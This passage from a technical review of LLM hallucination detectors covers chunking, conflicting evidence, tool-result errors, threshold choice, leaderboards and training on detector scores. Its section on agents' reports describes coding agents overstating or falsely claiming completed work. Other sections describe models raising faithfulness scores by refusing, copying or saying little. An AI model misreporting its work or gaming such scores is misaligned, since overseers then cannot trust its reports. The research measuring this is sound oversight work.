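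Some of the supposedly equivalent negations in the long-document test changed the meaning, which may partly explain why the problem looks much larger there. MiniCheck's score for legal summaries fell from 0.84 to 0.40. In one printed example, the edit changed a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics into a statement that they do not. An entailment model classified 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradicting the originals, compared with about 5% or less for every other kind of edit. Mujahid and colleagues argue that a sentence can look contradictory while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning, but that cannot explain the printed example, where the score should fall. The real failure may be that AlignScore's average for the stories rose slightly after negation.

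The test therefore cannot show how well current detectors handle negation. A better test would use short pairs like the clinic ones, and a person would check each pair.

### Claims that rest on several passages

Many detectors split a long source into blocks, which can separate the facts that a claim depends on. Godbole and Jia isolated this effect by running the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model on whole sources and on blocks of about 500 words. When no single block contained all of the claim's matching word pairs, splitting changed more than 10% of verdicts from supported to unsupported on eight of 11 datasets. The opposite change always affected less than 5% of verdicts.

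Retrieving only the most similar source sentences causes the same problem. Using single sentences retrieved from the court judgments, AlignScore gave the human-written summaries an average score of 0.36. Adding the two neighbouring sentences on each side raised this to 0.64. MiniCheck's average rose from 0.47 to 0.60 with the same change, and was 0.84 with the full judgment, as shown in the earlier table. SummaC-ZS gained only 0.03, probably because it still compares single sentences.

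Mujahid and colleagues also looked at dense claims, which they define as summary sentences that resemble many parts of the source. In the legal texts and stories, denser claims scored lower, most sharply with AlignScore and BARTScore. In the sets of scientific papers, they often scored higher, perhaps because several papers repeated the same point. Nobody had labelled these sentences as faithful or unfaithful, so some of the lower scores may be correct.

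Models that can process a whole document at once avoid the harm done by splitting it, but they can still accept a claim when only part of it has support. In a test by Lei and colleagues that deleted a sentence needed to support each claim, even the best FactCG model wrongly accepted almost half of the claims.

### Added details that are true

An LLM judge may accept "Leeds, a city in Yorkshire" because of facts it learned in training, even if the source doesn't mention Yorkshire. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this influence with altered Wikipedia articles. GPT-4o-mini scored two summaries, one that agreed with the altered article and one that was true but conflicted with it. It wrongly scored the true summary higher in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

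The effect is small, but the test is fairly easy because the true summary directly contradicts the article. A true detail that the source doesn't mention is harder for the judge to notice. Among recent models, the prompt and how the model interprets it seem to matter most. In the comparison by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged many more correct answers than Claude Opus 4.7 with the same prompt. A prompt that explicitly forbids outside facts and includes an example is a sensible precaution.

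### Unfamiliar domains and languages

Huang and Lane found that trained detectors lose accuracy on new tasks, and an unfamiliar source format alone can cause the drop. When the source was a structured data record instead of prose, only 25% of the sentences that AlignScore flagged contained an error, and it caught 43% of the sentences that had one. Its F1 was 0.29, compared with 0.49 for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck and 0.64 for GPT-5-mini. Larger models have probably seen more structured data in their general training.

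Legal language caused the most instability in the long-document tests, and scientific papers the least. A detector that handles paraphrased news well may therefore need separate testing on contracts or court judgments.

Most of this evidence is in English. Aarnes and Setty found that training on altered English numbers also helped slightly in Spanish, raising accuracy from 96.4% to 97.5% without any Spanish examples. But the untrained model was already good at the task, and Spanish is well represented in the text language models learn from, so the result may not carry over to languages with much less text, such as Sinhala.

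## Checking instructions, long documents and tool results

Most of the tests so far compared a claim with one fairly short text. A real prompt may also contain a request with several conditions, hundreds of pages of documents, an earlier conversation or the output of software tools. A detector then has to find the right text to compare with the claim, and sometimes also check the output against the request.

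### Answers that ignore the request

Suppose a user supplies the clinic text and asks, "In one sentence, how many children did the Leeds clinic treat last year?" The model replies, "The Leeds clinic treated 4,200 patients last year." The source supports this reply, so a detector that checks replies only against the source will pass it, even though the user asked about children.

Many detectors never receive the question. The prompts that Si and colleagues tested, for example, have slots only for a document and a claim. Supplying the question doesn't help if the prompt includes an instruction to pass irrelevant or incomplete answers, as the one in *Reasoning's Razor* does. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that refuses every question scores 100% on faithfulness. ChatGPT-5-mini came close to this when prompted not to make things up, with nearly perfect faithfulness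 in the same tests in which it failed to find the facts.

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, detect answers that ignore the request by breaking the request into constraints, much as other methods break the output into claims. They call a response an "intent hallucination" if it omits part of the request or answers something the user did not ask. In their example, GPT-4o is asked to list explorers from Spain and includes Magellan, while noting that he was born in Portugal.

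A language model first sorts the constraints into three groups. Mandatory constraints concern the subject, action, place and time, important ones concern qualifiers and quantities, and optional ones cover the rest. The model then decides whether the response satisfies each constraint, and the score is

CS = 10 × Σ α_c S(c, y) / Σ α_c

where α_c is the weight of constraint c's group and S(c, y) is 1 if response y satisfies c and 0 if not. With illustrative weights of 3 for mandatory constraints and 2 for important ones, the reply about 4,200 patients scores as follows.

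| Constraint | Weight | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Give a number of people treated | 3 | Yes |
| Count only children | 3 | No |
| Refer to the Leeds clinic | 3 | Yes |
| Refer to last year | 3 | Yes |
| Use one sentence | 2 | Yes |

The score is 10 × 11/14, or 7.9, which Hao and colleagues would class as partial satisfaction, but a user would call the reply wrong. As with averages over claims, the list of failed constraints is more useful than the score.

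Hao and colleagues built FaithQA, a benchmark of 20,068 requests, and tested models on samples from it. In half of the task types, they removed a text that the request depended on, and the correct response was to point out that it was missing. The table gives the share of responses that satisfied every constraint.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with several conditions | 49% | 37% |
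| Stories | 38% | 34% |
| Poems | 40% | 60% |
| Evaluating a response, one input missing | 9% | 29% |
| Relating three articles, one missing | 12% | 15% |
| Summarising three articles, one missing | 6% | 9% |

These models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The kinds of failure are more informative. When an article was missing, models sometimes invented one, and an ordinary faithfulness detector has a good chance of catching this because no source supports the invention. Omitted conditions are harder to catch. On the factual questions, 30% to 64% of GPT-4o's flawed answers contained no factual error, depending on topic and difficulty.

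Hao and colleagues also conclude that performance falls consistently as constraints are added, but their results are mixed. Llama 3 70B did better on the harder culture and history questions than on the easier ones.

On 1,000 responses, the constraint score had a mean squared error of 0.50 against human scores, compared with 4.72 for a language model that rated each response as a whole from 1 to 10. The human graders also scored each constraint separately, which favoured the constraint score. The comparison shows that a model can apply this rubric much as people do, but it doesn't show whether users would agree with the rubric.

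### Reading everything, scoring chunks or retrieving first

When a source is long, developers have to choose how much of it the detector processes at once. BERT's limit of 512 tokens is too short for many news articles. Newer encoders and general language models can process far more text, but they use more compute to check each claim.

The usual alternative is to divide the source into chunks, score the claim against each and keep the best score, as AlignScore does. This takes little compute and shows which chunk supports the claim. *ORION Grounded in Context* (2025) adds a search step for collections too large to score in full. It splits the output into claims, discards those that are not factual, retrieves the most relevant chunks for each remaining claim and gives each claim-chunk pair to an entailment model.

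Both methods can reject a faithful claim when its evidence is in two places. Suppose that the clinic's figures come from a long annual report. Page 3 states, "The Leeds clinic treated 4,200 patients last year", and page 40 states, "Last year, 310 of the Leeds clinic's patients were children." Sentence D, "The clinic treated about 3,900 adults last year", follows from the two pages together. An entailment model might give these probabilities, invented for illustration:

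| Text given to the model | Probability that it supports D |
|---|---|
| Chunk with page 3 | 0.15 |
| Chunk with page 40 | 0.10 |
| Best single chunk | 0.15 |
| Both chunks joined | 0.85 |

With a threshold of 0.5, scoring against the best single chunk gives a false alarm. Retrieval helps only if it finds both pages and the detector scores them together. If the detector scores them separately, as *ORION* does, the best score is still 0.15.

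Chunking can split even evidence that appears in one place. *SEEK* (2026) warns that fixed and sentence-based boundaries can cut off decisive information. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (2025) tries to address this inside the model. It encodes the chunks separately, then combines their internal representations with a learned attention layer so that the verdict can draw on several chunks.

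In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) present HallDetect, a detector that uses several chunk sizes instead of one. It divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 chunks, and scores every claim against all of them. The largest chunk is the whole document, so the entailment model can in principle use distant facts together, provided that it can process a text of that length.

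On the news summaries used to test QAGS, HallDetect's F1 was 0.73 to 0.77, depending on which language model extracted the claims. The same entailment model scored 0.64 when it compared the whole summary with the whole article. HallDetect caught at least 96% of the unfaithful summaries, but 36% to 42% of its flags were false alarms. Because HallDetect both splits the summary into claims and varies the chunk size, the experiment cannot show which change helped. Oukelmoun and colleagues say pronouns are the main weak point, because a chunk that starts with "it" can seem to contradict a claim about something else.

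A model that reads everything at once avoids these problems but may still fail to connect the facts. In *DocScope* (2026), a test of question answering on long documents, accuracy fell substantially when the pages with the evidence were further apart or in more separate clusters. The number of pages had a less regular effect. Mujahid and colleagues, whose stress test covered court judgments and other long texts, also describe evidence in long sources as dispersed and full of cross-references.

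There is little direct evidence on detectors. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) tests whole-document checking on sources of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, but a language model inserted the errors, and detectors often do better on inserted errors than on natural ones. A sensible compromise is to score chunks first, then have a stronger model read the retrieved passages together, or the whole source, before rejecting a claim.

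### Sources that disagree

A RAG system may retrieve one page that dates the clinic's opening to 2019 and another that dates it to 2018. Keeping only the best support score would pass either date. HallDetect also looks for the strongest contradiction:

score(c) = max P(entailment | chunk, c) − max P(contradiction | chunk, c)

The two maxima can come from different chunks. For the claim that the clinic opened in 2019, the scores might look like this:

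| Retrieved pages | Best support | Best contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gives 2019 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| One gives 2019, another 2018 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| None gives a date | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The low score in the second row is a useful warning, but it is almost the same as the score for a claim that no page mentions. A detector should report both probabilities so that a user can tell whether the pages contradict a claim or just don't mention it.

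The detector still needs the conflict policy that Liu and colleagues recommend. If official records take priority over news articles, the date in the records is the faithful one. If the output must report disagreements, "The clinic opened in 2019" is unfaithful and "The sources give 2018 or 2019" is faithful. Researchers can test such policies on datasets like CONFACT, which pairs each question with conflicting evidence and a correct answer. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), which introduced CONFACT, retrieves only the five most relevant passages in its experiments, and this can leave out one side of a dispute.

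A detector also needs a rule for corrections in a conversation, normally that the later statement replaces the earlier one. Suppose a user writes, "The clinic treated 4,200 patients last year", and two messages later, "Sorry, that should be 4,020." A detector that scores each message separately would pass a summary with the old figure, because the first message fully supports it, and flag a summary with the new one, because the second message alone doesn't show what the number refers to.

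Writing the correction out in full ("The clinic treated 4,020 patients last year") only partly solves the problem. One message then supports each figure and another contradicts it, so HallDetect's formula scores both figures near zero. The system has to remove outdated statements before scoring, or give the messages in order to a model that can recognise a correction. HallDetect's best F1 on dialogue summaries was only 0.36, with a precision of 0.22, although that test did not isolate corrections.

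### Tool results

A model that calls the right tool can still misreport the result. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, collected 48,741 examples of such reports, 11,606 of them for testing. They started from ToolACE, a set of dialogues in which a model calls tools and answers a user. They distinguish four kinds of error. If a tool returned 4,200 patients and 310 children for the clinic, examples might be:

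| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer mismatch | "The clinic treated 310 patients." |
| Overgeneration | "The clinic treated 4,200 patients free of charge." |
| Undergeneration | The user asks for both figures, and the answer gives only one. |
| Missing tool | "I can also book you an appointment", when there is no booking tool. |

A detector needs the user's question to detect undergeneration and the list of available tools to detect a missing-tool error. Comparing the response with the tool's result alone is not enough to detect either.

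Many of the errors come from changing the tool's result but not the answer. For example, replacing 4,200 with 3,700 in the result makes a correct answer wrong, and the software can identify exactly which words are at fault. Other examples come from language models that added unsupported sentences, and from four small models that answered naturally. LLM judges judged that 2,155 (24%) of the 9,163 natural answers contained an error, and the most common type was undergeneration.

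In the first version of the data, 99% of the answers in the missing-tool examples ended with an offer that began "Would you like", which was an obvious shortcut for a classifier. Ivanov and colleagues reworded these offers and added similar ones to correct answers. Ten people then checked 500 examples and agreed with 90% to 97% of the labels, depending on the type.

The table gives F1 scores. In the span columns, a marked span counts as correct only if it overlaps closely with the labelled one. The averages include missing-tool errors.

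| Detector | Mismatch spans | Overgeneration spans | Average for spans | Average for whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect (large) | 10.7 | 55.2 | 44.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no examples | 52.8 | 66.8 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| Kimi 2.6, no examples | 56.1 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| ModernBERT, trained on ToolHACE | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 93.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on ToolHACE | 71.8 | 83.5 | 79.0 | 95.4 |

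LettuceDetect, as released, found unsupported additions fairly well but almost no mismatches. Its training data, RAGTruth, contains many more additions than conflicts, and the format of tool results was probably unfamiliar to it. Prompted language models did much better, even though they had no training on the task. Training on ToolHACE helped most with judging whole answers, where even the small ModernBERT scored almost 30 points higher than the prompted models.

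That lead partly reflects familiarity, because the same procedures produced the training and test examples. The span scores are also generous because they cover only faulty answers for which the detector identified the right type of error. The paper describes undergeneration as a weak point even for the best trained models, but this conflicts with its results, where those models have F1 scores of 90 to 93, compared with 58 or less for the prompted ones.

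### Withholding doubtful answers

Parchiev and colleagues tested using a detector to control which answers a user sees. Their system answers questions with SimpleMem, a store of facts from long past conversations. Before the model answers, one check tests whether the retrieved memories contain enough information. After it answers, another tests whether the memories support the answer. If a check fails, the system can search again or decline to answer.

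They used 476 questions from the benchmark LongMemEval, with GPT-5.4-mini as the detector. Accuracy on the answers that users saw rose from 62.4% without checks to 79.3% with both, and the share of unfaithful answers fell from 20.2% to 9.8%. But the system withheld 35.9% of its answers. Out of every 100 questions, the results were roughly:

| Checks | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
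| None | 62 | 38 | 0 |
| Enough information | 57 | 22 | 21 |
| Answer supported | 55 | 25 | 20 |
| Both | 51 | 13 | 36 |

With both checks, the system gave 25 fewer wrong answers but also 11 fewer correct ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, as it might for a question about a patient's medication, but not if users can easily spot mistakes.

The pattern held for two other memory systems. With both checks, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 51.0% on Mem0 and from 50.2% to 64.5% on LightMem, and the system withheld 36% to 38% of answers. Unfaithful answers also became less common according to a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 5. The separate judge matters because the unfaithfulness figures for SimpleMem are based on the same labels that Parchiev and colleagues used to train one of their detectors. They also set the cut-off by ranking the test answers, which a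 live system could not do. LongMemEval includes questions about facts that changed over time, but the published results do not include separate figures for them.

### Agents' reports and their logs

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands on their own. They usually finish with a report of what they did, and the log of their actions can serve as the source for checking it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real projects with the logs in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports.

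They also studied 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, and found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had sent them to the wrong repository. In another, an agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" based on a check of the previous version. Like sentence B, these reports attach a real result to the wrong thing.

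Log checks can be partly mechanical. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Twelve models reviewed sets of files in 1,140 runs and left at least one file unopened in 68% of them. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27% it did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review demanding, so these rates do not apply to agents' work in general.

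Reports of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) found nine final reports that conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial work or failure conflicted with the logs.

Language models vary widely in how well they check such claims. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare claims with logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder accepted 36%, with a kappa of 0.19 between them. For example, the coder rejected "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through test files but never run them.

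Yang and colleagues got much better results with GPT-6 Astra. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, the model caught 60% of them, with a macro-F1 of 80.4. Their detector, FaithDetector, uses the same model but tells it to check observations, the evidence for them, how much was completed and technical explanations. It caught 87%, with a macro-F1 of 93.1 and fewer false alarms among the labelled claims. The scoring apparently ignored alarms about anything the annotators had not labelled, so users might see more false alarms than these results indicate. In one known false alarm, FaithDetector flagged a claim that a file existed because no log entry confirmed it. The annotators had accepted the claim as a safe inference because the installation command normally creates that file.

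## Setting a threshold and using the scores

A detector that does well in tests can still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are unfaithful, and a detector is right about 90% of the unfaithful claims and 90% of the faithful ones. In 1,000 claims, it flags 45 of the 50 unfaithful ones and 95 of the 950 faithful ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags (32%) are correct. Using the share of flagged claims as the hallucination rate would give 14%, nearly three times the true rate.

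The size of the problem depends on the base rate, the share of claims that really are unfaithful. The table shows the same detector at four base rates.

| Base rate | Rate the detector reports | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

A test set with equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful claims corresponds to the last row, while a good model's everyday output is probably closer to the first two rows. As models improve, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms even if the detector stays equally accurate.

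False alarms also add up over long answers. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of faithful sentences and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of faithful ten-sentence answers. Reducing that to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per sentence. Real errors probably cluster, since a detector that wrongly flags one legal phrase is likely to wrongly flag the next, so the share of answers affected may be lower than 40%.

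### Correcting a reported rate

Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can work back to the true hallucination rate. Let p be the true rate, r the rate that the detector reports, s its recall (the share of unfaithful claims it flags) and f its false-alarm rate (the share of faithful claims it flags). The reported rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

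p = (r − f) / (s − f)

For the detector above, p = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true rate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for the accuracy of a model's answers and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating prevalence from an imperfect test. In practice nobody knows s and f exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set of outputs that people have labelled, and adds a confidence interval.

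The interval can be wide. If the calibration set has 100 faithful claims and the detector flags ten of them, the estimated false-alarm rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about six points. If the detector then flags 14% of the claims being evaluated, the true rate of unfaithful claims could be anywhere from zero to about 12%, even if recall is known exactly. With 1,000 faithful claims in the calibration set, the range narrows to roughly 3% to 7%. When unfaithful claims are this rare, an error in the recall estimate matters much less, so it makes sense to spend most of the labelling effort on faithful claims.

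The denominator, s − f, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the other estimates, and Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the corrected rate can then be less accurate than the raw one. He also tested a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the detector only to adjust them:

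estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (detector's rate on all outputs − detector's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to reduce random error. Suppose people find 6% of the claims in a labelled sample unfaithful, and the detector flags 15% of that sample but 14% of all outputs. With λ = 0.5, the estimated rate of unfaithful claims is 6 + 0.5 × (14 − 15), or 5.5%. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the detector was weak.

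### Comparing two models

A detector's error rates can differ between models, so rates measured on one model may not hold for another. For example, if model X copies heavily and model Y paraphrases, a detector that raises more false alarms on paraphrases will have a higher false alarm rate on model Y.

| Model | True rate | Recall | False-alarm rate | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 90% | 5% | 9.3% |
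| Y | 3% | 90% | 12% | 14.3% |

Y is more faithful but looks worse. Applying the same correction to both models can't fix this, because it only divides the gap between them by J. With a J of 0.8, the misleading gap grows from 5 points to 6.25.

Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. Two LLM judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark. In mathematics, one of the judges, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.64 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.67 on Qwen's. In biology, its J was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's, and a comparison that used shared error rates ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The judges assessed correctness rather than faithfulness to a source, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

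Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before relying on shared error rates. This requires labelled outputs from each model, which offsets some of the work that sharing avoids. A statistically insignificant difference in J doesn't prove that sharing is safe, especially when two models are nearly tied.

### Choosing the threshold

Most detectors give a score, and a threshold determines which claims are flagged as unfaithful. Raising the threshold on a faithfulness score catches more unfaithful claims but also flags more faithful ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A missed error in a patient's medication list could do serious harm, while a false alarm might take a nurse one minute to check.

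A developer can choose a threshold in four steps:

1. Collect outputs from the actual application and have people label them.
2. Set some of the labelled outputs aside for the final test.
3. For each candidate threshold, count the misses and false alarms in the remaining outputs, and multiply each by its cost.
4. Take the threshold with the lowest total cost, and measure the detector's error rates on the outputs set aside.

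The fourth step needs separate data because a threshold chosen on one sample partly fits that sample's random variation. If the labelled sample has a higher error rate than normal output, the developer also has to reweight the counts to match the normal rate.

The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 claims, 50 of them unfaithful. The detector flags claims that score below the threshold, and each false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss.

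| Threshold | Errors missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost if a miss costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 19 | **44** | 144 | 769 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 57 | 67 | **107** | 357 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 190 | 192 | 200 | **250** |

Each threshold is the cheapest for one of the three costs, although the detector is the same throughout.

If the detector gives a reliable probability q that a claim is unfaithful, no search is necessary. Passing the claim has an expected cost of q × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

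q > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 30 times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag any claim whose probability of being hallucinated is above 1/31, or about 3%. But detectors' scores are often unreliable as probabilities, so it is safer to choose the threshold by counting mistakes on labelled data.

A detector's default threshold reflects its developers' choice of balance between false alarms and missed hallucinations, which may not suit other users. LettuceDetect, whose high scores mean "unsupported", uses 0.5. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes a similar detector for live systems with a default of 0.8, which users can change. The higher threshold should produce fewer false alarms and more misses. It would have the opposite effect on a detector whose high scores mean "faithful", so users need to know what high scores mean to interpret a threshold.

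A system can also use two thresholds. It passes claims that score above the higher one, blocks those that score below the lower one and sends the rest to a person. The gap between the thresholds then depends on how many claims people have time to read.

### Vectara's leaderboard

The best-known use of a detector to rank models is the hallucination leaderboard run by Vectara, which sells RAG software. Vectara launched a new version in November 2025 because leading models had similar scores near the top of the old one. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and sport. Vectara's commercial detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

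The leaderboard doesn't count refusals as hallucinations, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by declining difficult articles. Refusals are reported separately through the answer rate, the share of articles that a model properly summarised. Vectara's launch chart of the top 25 included only models with answer rates of at least 95%, but even a few refusals can hide errors. If a model hallucinates on 3.3% of the summaries it writes for 95% of the articles, and would have hallucinated on all the rest, its rate over all articles would be about 8%.

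At launch, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini-3-pro, a much more capable model that Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles.

With so many articles, the margin of error from sampling is only about 0.4 points for Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and 0.8 for Gemini-3-pro. The detector's mistakes are a larger source of uncertainty.

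Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the commercial HHEM-2.3 with the free HHEM-2.1-Open. It gives recall and balanced accuracy for summaries of council meetings, and the false-alarm rate follows from these two:

f = 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy

| Detector | Source length | Recall | Balanced accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Shorter | 34.5% | 63.4% | 7.6% |
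| HHEM-2.1-Open | Longer | 66.8% | 78.6% | 9.6% |
| HHEM-2.3 | Shorter | 58.6% | 77.9% | 2.8% |
| HHEM-2.3 | Longer | 73.2% | 86.0% | 1.2% |

The commercial version is clearly better, but it still missed between a quarter and two fifths of the unfaithful summaries. If it had the same error rates on the leaderboard's articles, the correction formula would change Gemini-2.5-flash-lite's 3.3% to 1.0% or 2.9%, depending on which row applies, and Gemini-3-pro's 13.6% to 19% or 17%.

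The gap between these two models therefore remains if HHEM judges both equally well. For false alarms alone to explain it, HHEM would have to flag about 12% of Gemini-3-pro's faithful summaries, at least four times the rates in the table. An increase that large could happen if Gemini-3-pro paraphrases or draws conclusions much more than the older models whose summaries HHEM-2.3 was tested on. When two models are one point apart, a one-point difference in their false-alarm rates is enough to reverse their order.

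The older leaderboard disagreed with human annotators on about a third of model pairs. This result doesn't directly apply to the new leaderboard, because the older one used HHEM-2.1-Open and, according to Tamber and colleagues, much shorter articles, with a median of about 217 words.

The instructions to the models also affect the ranking. The prompt includes the lines "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Under this rule, sentence D about the clinic's 3,900 adults is a mistake, even though it follows from the source by subtraction. The prompt also limits summaries to 20% of the article's length. A model that is good at combining facts may do badly under these conditions and well in an application that calls for analysis. This could be one reason several reasoning models had high rates, but people would have to label a sample of each model's flagged summaries to check, because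 HHEM's scores alone can't separate forbidden inferences from invented facts.

Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. In the launch announcement, it recommends HHEM and another of its products, the Vectara Hallucination Corrector, to readers who want fewer hallucinations. High hallucination rates make both products look more necessary. Nothing suggests that Vectara favours any model's developer, and its own researchers have published HHEM's weaknesses and proposed FaithJudge as a more accurate alternative. But outsiders can't fully check the figures, because the articles are private and the detector is commercial. Keeping the articles private does prevent developers from training their models on them.

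The leaderboard is a reasonable way to shortlist models for strict summarisation. A buyer choosing between two models ranked a few places apart would learn more by testing both on their own documents and having people label a few hundred summaries from each.

### Revising and training with the scores

A detector's scores can also make a model's output more faithful. The simplest way is to filter out answers that the sources don't support. Another is to return the flagged text to the model for revision. Developers can also use the scores in training, so that the model makes fewer errors to begin with.

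Researchers have trained summarisers on entailment scores since at least 2018. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes one from that year whose training reward was the entailment score of its summaries. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used reinforcement learning with an entailment model's score for each summary as the reward. This method needs no human-written summaries. They also examined its drawbacks, since more consistent summaries may be less informative or copy more of the source text.

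Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues compare revision with training in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (May 2026). They had language models turn doctors' notes on a hospital stay into discharge instructions for the patient, and they used two detectors. MedCat links medical terms in the notes and the summary to standard vocabularies and flags unsupported terms. The other, which they call MedAlign, is a language model prompted with detailed guidelines for marking errors.

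For revision, the detector puts tags around suspicious words, and the model rewrites the summary. This repeats until the detector finds nothing or the system reaches a fixed limit. Because the detector can raise false alarms, the prompt includes an instruction to keep flagged text that turns out to be accurate. It also includes an instruction to add important information that the summary left out, which discourages the model from deleting everything doubtful.

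For training, each original summary and its revised version form a pair, with the revision as the preferred one. The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation, a method that minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the revised summary, which is preferred, and y⁻ is the original. P is the probability that the model assigns to a summary during training, and P₀ is the probability it assigned before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. The loss falls as the model favours the revised summary over the original more than it did before training. After training, the model writes its summary in one step without a detector.

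Clinicians counted the errors without knowing which system had written each summary. Two of them marked each summary that Llama 3.1 8B had written and then settled their disagreements. They also rated relevance, with higher scores being better.

| Method for Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total errors | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 | 3.23 |
| Trained on clinicians' own summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 |
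| Revised without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 4.20 |
| Revised with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 | 4.13 |
| Revised with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 | 3.95 |
| Trained on revisions made with MedCat | 7 | 8 | 15 | 3.90 |

Training on clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the errors. Clinicians writing discharge instructions can draw on more than the notes given to the model, so their summaries contain details that the notes don't support. The model learned to add unsupported details too. The human-written summaries in XSum cause the same problem.

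Training on detector-guided revisions halved the errors, but only by reducing unsupported details. The number of contradicted claims stayed at eight. This limit matters for a hospital because a wrong dose can be as dangerous as an invented one.

The human counts are the study's main strength, since a model trained with a detector might score better on that detector without making fewer errors. But the counts are small. If errors occur independently, a fall from 29 to 22 could easily be chance, though a fall from 29 to 15 is less likely to be. The researchers also reported the best version of each method, which tends to exaggerate gains. For the smaller models, a single clinician counted the errors, and training cut them from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B. Seethakantha and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors' false alarms and misses limit both methods.

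### How a model can raise its score without improving

A faithfulness score measures only whether the output's claims have support, so a model trained to maximise the score can learn to copy the source or say very little. The table compares three summaries of the clinic text. The key facts are the clinic's founders, its opening date, its 4,200 patients and the 310 children among them.

| Summary | Claims supported | Key facts covered |
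|---|---|---|
| "Osei and Lindt founded the Leeds clinic, which opened in 2019 and treated 4,200 patients free of charge last year, 310 of them children." | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| "The clinic opened in 2019." | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| The whole source, copied | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The second and third summaries are perfect if judged only on faithfulness. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model that copied some or all of an article would technically avoid hallucinations. Vectara's length limit prevents a model from copying the whole article, but it can still copy a few sentences.

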